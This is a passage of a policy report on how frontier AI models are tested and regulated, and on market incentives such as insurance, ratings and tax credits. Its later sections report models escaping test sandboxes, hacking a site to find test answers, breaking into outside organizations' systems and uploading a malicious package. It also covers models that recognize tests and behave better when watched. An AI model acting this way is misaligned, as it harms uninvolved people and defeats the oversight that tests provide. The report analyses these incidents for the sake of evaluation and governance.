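Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the regulator a safety framework and a report on each model. They generally have to use independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

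The European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, so it has had little time to enforce the rules. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's marking rules. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers do not need its approval to release one.

The EU AI Act's duty to report incidents has a gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems (the finished products), not for the models inside them. The gap could matter most when a model causes harm during testing, before it is part of any product.

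California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited some releases and required audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from their own internal use of models.

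Under California's SB 53, a company must publish a report on a model's uses and limits before releasing it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the report must also summarize the results of any catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require a company to use them. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, leaving time for an auditing industry to grow, but legislators dropped that requirement.

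Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check compliance. The state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a serious weakness, because outsiders can easily see that a company has published a framework but can hardly tell whether it ran the tests properly. Still, a false statement about safety is riskier for a company under SB 53 than it was under a voluntary pledge.

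New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties begin in January 2027, takes a similar approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The consensus covers disclosure much more than what happens after a bad result.

| | Must the developer test? | Must it publish? | Must outsiders test? | Can anyone else stop a release? |
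|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies | Under its own rules | Its choice | No | No |
| 2026 accord | Must monitor safety, by its own methods | A timetable for controls | An auditor it hires | No |
| EU law and code | Yes | Mainly reports to the regulator | Usually, under the code | The regulator can restrict or withdraw a model |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | By the methods in its own framework | Yes | No | No |

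The European and Californian laws both cover models based on the computing power used to train them. A company knows this number before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Tech Policy Press notes that further training can give a model new abilities without taking it over the legal threshold. It recommends using computing power as a first screen, combined with tests for dangerous abilities.

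### America's voluntary framework and the June shutdown

The US government's approach changed abruptly in 2026. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not impose a licensing requirement.

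Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It objects that the government did not rely on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The models became available again on July 1.

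On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites a report that the government approved a broad launch on July 8. The paper argues that this arrangement amounts to licensing. Adam Conner, who wrote it, made the same argument in October in Lawfare, a legal publication. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June.

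The government completed the framework in early August but has not published it. Outsiders do not know which models it covers or who may read it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

The June order requires no tests, publication or outside evaluators, yet the government used other powers to make a release decision. This may have prevented harm, since Mythos could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But a company cannot prepare for a test if it doesn't know the threshold. The public also cannot tell whether officials are responding to danger or punishing a company they dislike. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military contracts.

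Commentators disagreed over the remedy. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the main parts of a workable system and should have been mandatory. An article in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully impose a permit system without authority from Congress. The James Madison Institute had warned that any mandatory checkpoint would become a political tool, and preferred voluntary sharing with CAISI a few weeks before release. Events since then support its worry about political power but weaken its case for voluntary sharing, because the government gained much of that power through a nominally voluntary system.

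### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it on testing advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
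|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models? | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release decision | Government can block a dangerous model | Approval needed before release | Commerce Secretary can block a model |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | A license sets the conditions for release | Models must meet government standards |

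The MONITOR Act would put the current informal approval system into law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. Such tests matter because a model can speed up AI research or break into a computer even if it is never sold. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three but criticize its timing, since most measures would take effect only after 18 months.

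A bipartisan group that included Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have overridden some new state laws. The revised bill would not, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. The bill has already changed considerably, so it is too early to assume that any of these provisions will become law.

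The choice between private and government testers is partly practical. In a commentary on another proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that a release requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to test every new model. It suggested that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five leading developers. Private verifiers could offer a wider range of expertise. But if developers choose and pay them, a verifier that fails too many models may lose business.

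### How reliable published evaluations are

The reviews of the White House pledge counted what companies disclosed, so they don't show whether the companies' tests were any good. More informative evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report's evidence was too weak to support such a confident claim, though it did not show that the risk was high.

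Outside review can also improve what a company publishes. METR examined two successive versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and wrote that it expected the public report to be revised to resemble the later version (METR, 2026).

Anthropic's next general risk report, in August, ran to 186 pages. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that its models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic also disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that help detect dangerous chemical and biological requests. A company can therefore test its models well and still overlook a failure in the safeguards it relies on.

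According to the public version of the same report, AI had made Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

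This small difference mattered because Anthropic had set its threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. The public wording therefore understated the acceleration where it affected a safety decision.

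METR separately estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. If the uncertainty is proportionally symmetrical, the midpoint is √(1.3 × 3), or about 1.97, so the true figure is almost as likely to be above two as below it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold. On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

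A rule based on the speed of AI research would need to allow for much more uncertainty than an exhaust limit does. It might, for example, require extra precautions once there was a substantial chance of crossing the threshold, instead of waiting for proof.

Outside testers also depend on the terms of access. METR based its October review of a different part of the August report only on the report itself, and Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

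For the November assessment, METR got far more access and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the material could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate reason, since publishing research methods to prove they are dangerous could spread them. But without that evidence, outsiders must trust METR's judgment instead of checking it.

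These reviews cover one company, Anthropic, which invited scrutiny, so they are poor evidence about companies that allow less. Its mistakes are visible partly because it disclosed more than it had to.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use if it has learned to recognize tests. Invented scenarios often contain clues that they are tests, such as a fictional company or a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat. A machine-written PulseAugur summary of METR's sabotage review lists this problem among METR's concerns about the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6.

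Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 percent of real cases, but recognizes four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehavior in only 2 percent of runs. Repeating the same test would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10 percent.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognize an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognize a safety test without anyone intending it. Testers can make their scenarios more like ordinary work, check the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized the test, and compare the results with records of real use. None of these methods is sufficient alone. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and records of real use are available only after people have started relying on the model.

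### Tests that reached real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated environment during tests of dangerous abilities. According to Willison (2026), one model hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test it was taking.

Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

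In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic found runs that the first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

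The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. It was also running without its usual safeguards against hacking. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to conceal what they did.

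AISI's test went wrong for a different reason. Its testers had deliberately provided internet access, which was their standard practice at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. This rate is much higher than in Anthropic's records, but the two are not directly comparable. AISI tested one very capable model with open internet access and counted a broader range of actions, while Anthropic searched many runs that may never have reached the internet.

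The incidents resemble the airbag deaths in that a safety measure harmed people who had not chosen the risk. But the harm in these incidents came from poor containment, which testers already know how to improve. They can block network access, verify the block before each run, and watch the test as it happens. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default.

Cutting a model off from the internet contains it better, but makes its task less realistic and may help it recognize a test. A convincing imitation of the internet would reduce the problem but takes time and money to build. The extra expense seems worthwhile for the most capable hacking models, because the people an escape would put at risk have not agreed to take part in the test.

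The incidents also show the limits of incident-reporting laws. Anthropic did not notice the January break-in until August, so it could not have reported it before then. Even if the company had noticed sooner, state law might not have required a report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the Californian and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally involve actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, or a model using deception to evade its developer's controls. A break-in that did little damage could fall outside these definitions. A rule on testing could instead require companies to keep network records and report any unauthorized access.

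### Would requirements freeze the science or build it?

The main argument against requiring evaluations is that nobody yet knows how to do them well. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organization that favors independent verifiers, said of AI rules that "freezing them in place won't work." He still supported the FRONTIER Act because it would leave much of the work to competing verifiers.

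The saturated tests are good evidence for this worry. If a law passed in early 2026 had named Anthropic's best tests of automated research, companies might still have been running them at the end of the year, although the tests could no longer detect further progress. Companies could also train their models to pass a fixed public test without making the models safer. Officials might then mistake a high score for protection, and developers would have less money and staff for better tests.

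Supporters of requirements reply that the science is weak partly because companies control the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI evaluation lacks rigor and recommend policies that would produce evidence for later rules. They also want legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, since companies might otherwise sue them or close their accounts.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. Acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, but waiting could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own methods but requires them to disclose the evidence, so that legislators can write better rules later. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state still needs stronger testing organizations and better incident reports. Several of them also worked on the California report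 that inspired the law, so they are not neutral judges of it.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical, arguing that SB 53 mostly produces disclosures of what companies intend, whereas safety requires demonstrated abilities and verified compliance. The criticism is fair, since a company can describe an excellent process and carry it out badly. But the two views are compatible if legislators treat disclosure as a first step and use what they learn.

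There is little evidence yet that legal requirements have improved evaluation. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and that year's most revealing findings came from voluntary access, government testers and companies' searches of their own records. Voluntary arrangements can therefore advance the science, but they also let the company set the terms, which included a veto over METR's October review and the removal of key evidence from its November assessment.

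Legislators could change those terms without choosing a permanent test. They could require companies to give qualified testers secure access, explain how they ran each test and report any break-ins. Testers could still replace a method that stopped working. Some information would have to stay secret, but a regulator could see it and publish whether it supported the company's conclusions.

A release decision is harder to design because it needs a threshold, and the best measures are still uncertain. A mistaken refusal could keep a useful medical or security tool from the public, and a dangerous model approved by mistake could spread until it can't be recalled. The government could limit mistaken refusals with short deadlines, published reasons and court appeals. It already made release decisions in June 2026 without any of these protections, so it might still make them even if a release law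 were rejected because the science is immature.

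## Customers, insurers, ratings and tax credits as pressure on AI developers

The laws on testing AI models leave many decisions to developers. Customers, insurers and raters can influence those decisions without any legal requirement, and so can governments that offer financial incentives such as tax credits.

### Reliability, which buyers can compare

Buyers don't want a model that makes up facts, and they can now compare models on this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes how often leading models guess at questions they can't answer.

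Such a rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly on the questions it fails to answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60 percent of the rest, while another answers 60 correctly and guesses wrongly on 5 percent of the rest. The first gives 12 wrong answers and the second 2, but the first also gives 20 more correct ones. A law firm might prefer the second and a novelist the first. Published figures let each choose and give developers a reason to improve without a mandate.

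Business buyers seem to care about AI safeguards. In a survey of 1,169 business decision-makers reported by Supply Chain Dive, most said their companies set stricter requirements for AI software than for other technology. More than two-thirds would pay extra for AI features, but only if the seller could show value or productivity gains. In a survey by the analyst firm Futurum, 51 percent named data handling and privacy among their main criteria for choosing an AI supplier, while 45 percent named price. Sellers appear less concerned. The research firm Gartner's *AI Vendor Race* (Lee, 2026) reports that heads of technology companies rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities, and advises them to add safeguards because these speed up sales.

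Dissatisfied customers may still find it hard to switch models. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent said their company had replaced the model inside a working product in the past year. Of those companies, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13 percent found the change almost effortless. So developers can lose customers over poor reliability, but a small lapse probably won't drive many away.

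Even for ordinary mistakes, the company that trains the model may do too little. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b ÷ n^β

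where n is the amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost from imperfect training, and β measures how quickly more data helps. If β is one-half, halving the extra cost takes four times as much data.

Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. The developer's training helps every agency, but the developer has to bargain with each one over its fee, so it recovers only part of the gain. Suppose extra training costs $1 million and saves three agencies $500,000 each. If the developer can capture half of those savings through higher fees, it gets only $750,000 and doesn't do the training, although the developer and agencies together would gain $500,000. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises investment in safety, but a very strict one can slow adoption or drive the developer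 out of the market. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, for which the customer's own losses are a much poorer guide to the total harm.

### What people pay to protect themselves and others

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) estimates how much privacy is worth to users in dollars. In June 2026, 1,999 American users each made six choices between hypothetical AI plans that differed in monthly price and three features. Comparing each feature's effect on these choices with the effect of an extra dollar a month shows what the feature is worth to them.

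| Feature | Average value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value users placed on avoiding human readers rose to $15.24. But the purchases were hypothetical, and only 18 percent of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more privacy tools, and knowing predicted this use better than concern about privacy did. The cause could run the other way, since people who want to protect themselves look up the policy. Still, the pattern resembles the airbag market before buyers had heard from survivors, and better information might increase sales of more private plans.

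A trustworthy label could provide that information. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people could bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and their average bid was close to the theoretically best one. Real labels rarely offer such a firm guarantee, so they would probably sell for less.

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of qualities than those that protect the buyer. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, they asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems for medical, financial and educational use. Participants cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency, and relatively little about sustainability and solidarity. The largest group, 47 percent, had no clear preference for any ethical principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues see this as support for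 regulatory oversight.

People answer differently as citizens than as customers. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 respondents chose between proposed ways of governing AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Making safety the objective raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points, although the effect ranged from about 1 point in one country to 22 in another. Leaving governance to technology firms lowered that chance by about 3 points. People can want a rule and still decline to pay for safety on their own without contradicting themselves, because one customer's payment does almost nothing to protect the public, just as one Los Angeles driver could do almost nothing about smog.

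Some customers act on behalf of others. In late February 2026 Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon instead. The next day Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios (*Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). U.S. uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent in a day, according to Lee (*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, 2026).

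That rise may have involved only a small share of users. If one user in 1,000 removes the app on an ordinary day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. In Zou's survey four months later, ChatGPT was still the main assistant of 58 percent of users and Claude of 7 percent. Deleting a free app is also easy, and the dispute was national news, so customers are unlikely to react as strongly to a company that quietly cuts its testing for biological weapons.

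### Ratings without a crash test

Crash-test ratings gave carmakers a reason to compete on safety, and several people have proposed similar ratings for AI. In *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, Frazier (2023) proposes a consortium modeled on IIHS, the insurers' crash-test institute. The consortium would keep updating its tests as models improved and publish results that ordinary people could use. Frazier later co-wrote the R Street Institute's argument against hasty AI rules.

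The consortium would have trouble hiring, because AI companies pay very high salaries and offer researchers the best equipment. Frazier suggests competing on pay at first and on prestige later. Funding could come from AI insurers if a market for AI insurance develops, from a trust set up by the largest developers, or from the Federal Reserve, outside the yearly budget process. Funding from insurers would be closest to the IIHS model. A trust would need strong safeguards against influence from the companies that paid into it.

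Deciding what to test is a harder problem. Frazier acknowledges that car crashes are immediate and visible, while some AI harms may develop over years and puzzle even experts. The proposal's main example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that measures progress toward human-level skill. A high score shows buyers that a model is capable, but not whether it is safe. In The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, Frazier extends the idea to other new technologies and leaves the choice of tests open. Frazier also praises IIHS there for reporting low-speed crash results as repair bills in dollars. Nobody has an equally clear unit for a model's tendency to deceive its users.

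Existing AI safety scores mostly grade what companies publish and promise. They have made companies easier to compare, and a low grade can embarrass them. But while the Future of Life Institute was grading them, several developers weakened their promises to pause, and there is no good evidence that any company has lost many customers because of an F.

Zou's figures on trust suggest why grades may have little effect. Among people who ranked both companies' assistants, 59 percent trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, which fits Anthropic's top ranking in the institute's index. However, 76 percent of Claude's users put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of people who had heard of it but not used it. People who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it. But if the gap comes from experience, people are judging safety by how an assistant treats them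 in ordinary use, which doesn't show how well a model resists misuse by a terrorist.

A rating could still encourage companies to protect strangers if it combined that protection with qualities buyers want in a single score, as Euro NCAP did when it put pedestrian safety into its overall star rating. A hospital using the rating to find the most reliable model would then also favor developers with strong protections against misuse. The rater would have to set a minimum for each part, or a company could earn a top score through reliability alone.

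### Insurance and liability

When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline had to honor it. Businesses would like insurance against such mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 90 percent of business leaders wanted coverage designed for generative AI and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. Trout works for a company that specializes in AI insurance and so has an interest in the market's growth, but the co-authors include academics and people at established insurers and AI developers.

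How strongly insurance pushes a business to be careful depends on the wording of the policy. As of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, came from policies that did not mention AI. Under such policies, careful and careless businesses pay the same. Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which gives a business a reason to be careful but leaves it uninsured against those losses. A few have started to cover AI explicitly, on terms that vary widely.

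Explicit cover has the most potential to spread safeguards, because an insurer can demand an audit or charge less for good test results. For example, American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study electrical fire hazards and certify equipment. Its mark became a condition of getting insurance, and legislators later wrote it into law. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives a more recent example, in which rising premiums led owners of commercial buildings to install new roofs and make other improvements. The paper argues that insurance and audits can work alongside regulation, but does not claim that markets alone are enough.

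Insurers handle frequent small losses much better than rare, very large ones. Suppose 10,000 businesses use AI, and a mistake costs a business $100,000. In the first column below, each business has its own 1 percent chance of a mistake each year. In the second, they all use the same model, which has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that affects every business at once.

| | Separate mistakes | One shared fault |
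|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost in an ordinary year | About $10 million | $0 |
| Cost in a 1-in-100 bad year | About $12 million | $1 billion |

An insurer that collected $15 million a year could easily cover the separate mistakes and would quickly learn which safeguards work. If half the businesses adopted a safeguard that halved their mistakes, they would make about 25 claims in the first year against 50 from the others, a large enough difference to justify a discount. To cover the shared fault, the insurer would have to collect the same premiums for 67 years to reach $1 billion. It might also see no claims for decades, and so be unable to tell a good safeguard from a useless one.

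Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a fault in one could produce thousands of claims at once. Models also change so fast that last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. Insurers can partly make up for this by testing systems directly before setting a price. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to manage disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For costlier disasters, they propose a mutual insurance fund owned by the developers, bonds that pass some of the risk to investors, and government support.

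For now, they suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the company that supplied the model. This protects insurers but removes their financial reason to press the few developers whose faults could do the most damage. Government support has a similar weakness, because a developer that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. The government could reduce this problem by charging for the support and requiring tests in return.

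Legal liability also becomes a weaker incentive when the potential harm exceeds what a developer is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million a year, and it has at most a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. When the potential harm is smaller than the developer's worth, liability can work well, because it gives the company a reason to care about people who are not its customers.

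Investors may demand safeguards too, if a project's results are very uncertain. Moreira Tomei and colleagues value an AI project as

E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how much the return could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Take a project with an expected return of $100 million, a variation of $40 million and a λ of one-half, which makes it worth $80 million. A safeguard that costs $5 million and halves the variation raises the value to $85 million, so an investor should want it. But the formula normally counts only the company's own returns. Harm to strangers affects it only through lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation.

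### Arbel's plan to pay for safety

In *Catalytic Regulation*, law professor Arbel (2026) proposes that the American government reward safety instead of requiring it. Congress had little interest in mandates when the paper was written in April 2026, and Arbel also argued that nobody yet knew enough to write good ones.

| Reward | Who receives it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for safety research | Developers | The 1983 law that encouraged drugs for rare diseases |
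| Tax credit for using certified AI, for example 10 percent per token | Businesses and individuals | Tax advantages for energy-efficient appliances |
| Priority in government contracts, quicker security clearances and access to government data | Developers that lead on safety | Federal spending on COVID-19 vaccines |
| A presidential medal and a public ranking | About three medal winners a year, and all ranked developers | The Baldrige award for business quality |

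Arbel acknowledges that the leading developers do not lack money. The research credit is meant to change how they use each additional dollar or computer chip. OpenAI, for example, publicly promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to its team working on controlling very advanced AI, but according to Arbel the team received only 1 to 2 percent.

The main objection to a tax credit for safety research is that such research is hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable. Studies have found that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, even if nobody has worked on safety. Arbel replies that auditors could check developers' claims, and that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so diverting a modest safety credit would gain them little and could damage their reputations.

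That reply deals with fraud better than with ordinary accounting. Suppose a developer already spends $500 million a year on safety research and a 20 percent credit leads it to spend $550 million. The government pays $110 million for $50 million of extra research, much as West Germany gave tax relief to diesel owners whose cars already qualified. A credit on only the increase would cost $10 million, but a company could then reclassify $50 million of existing work as safety research and collect the same $10 million without doing anything new. This would be easy to do because much of that work does serve both safety and other purposes.

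Money may also be less scarce than computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that uses 50 percent of its computing for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. More computing for safety has to come from one of the other two. Taking it from capability research, unlike taking it from customers, also slows progress in capability and so gives safety research more time. In the main scenario, a well-timed shift of computing from customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, but the starting figure is an assumption. A tax credit would leave the choice to the developer, which may take the computing from wherever it would lose least.

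Arbel's credit for buyers avoids some of these difficulties because it depends on whether a model is certified, not on how much the developer spent on research. If a certified model costs 8 percent more than its rival, a 10 percent credit makes it cheaper. The credit would also give foreign developers that want American customers an incentive to certify their models. It would do little for people who use free versions, and in Zou's survey only 32 percent of ChatGPT users had a paid plan.

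The buyers' credit depends entirely on the certificate, because a credit based on weak tests would pay people to buy models that only look safer. Arbel wants the certificate to cover resistance to attack, deception and misuse, but accepts that a full set of criteria may not exist yet and suggests starting with commonsense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. West Germany's tax breaks for cleaner cars, by contrast, could rely on exhaust limits that any laboratory was able to check.

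Arbel thinks prestige is harder to fake than spending, and cites an official estimate that the Baldrige award produced benefits worth about 820 times its cost. He also points to a federal program that publicly recognizes safe workplaces, whose members have injury rates about 50 percent below the industry average. But the safest workplaces are the most likely to join, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of recognition. Developers can game a public ranking by training their models for its tests. A medal awarded by experts is less vulnerable to this, and cheap enough to be worth trying.

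### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

A subsidy that fails to separate safety from capability could do harm. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when computing becomes cheaper for companies that are racing to develop AI. Each company divides its computing between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts them all:

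p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α ÷ p^θ

Here X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing used for performance p and safety s, and A and B measure how productive that computing is. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with more computing, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. The company avoids causing a disaster with probability s ÷ (1 + s).

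Suppose α and β are both one-half and a company starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster (s = 9). If cheaper chips let it use four times as much computing for each purpose, its safety s is multiplied by 4^(α − θβ).

| θ | New value of s | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.7 | 93% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 82% |

Cheaper computing helps if θ is below α ÷ β, which is 1 in this case, and hurts if θ is above it. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when identical companies were free to choose how to split their computing. They solved the model numerically for many sets of values but did not prove the result in general. The value of θ for real AI systems is uncertain, so it is hard to know whether cheaper computing would help or hurt.

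Helping only one company can also backfire. A modest subsidy may lead it to race faster or lead its rivals to neglect safety, even if it is somewhat more careful than they are. In the model, a huge subsidy has the opposite effect, because rivals can hardly compete and the leader can concentrate on safety. But that result assumes that a company cares only about winning. Real companies also earn more from more capable AI even when they have no close rival. And few voters would want the government to create an AI monopoly in the hope that it would be careful.

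Arbel's research credit would lower the price of safety work alone. Jensen and colleagues did not study this case, which looks more promising. However, if auditors cannot tell safety research from other research, the credit becomes a general subsidy for computing and carries the same risk.

### Governments as customers

Unlike most customers, a government has a reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people, because it is responsible for them too. Public agencies helped spread stability control in Sweden through their purchasing, and in 1964 Los Angeles County got cleaner cars from Ford by threatening to buy elsewhere. Arbel's proposal to favor safer developers in federal contracts would use the same power. It would require no new tax credit, and an agency can change its purchasing terms faster than a legislature can change a law.

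The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can also use its purchasing power against safeguards. The agreement that passed to OpenAI was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Military planners may have good reasons to want fewer restrictions, but developers that saw a rival lose a contract over its safeguards have a reason to keep their own flexible. A purchasing preference would encourage safety more dependably if a law set the criteria for every department, so that a single buyer could not reverse them.

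Developers that don't sell to the government can also ignore its purchasing terms, and those that do could offer it a special version with extra safeguards while selling the ordinary model to everyone else. Purchasing preferences should therefore cover how a company tests and protects all its models, including those it uses only internally.

### Private regulators under government license

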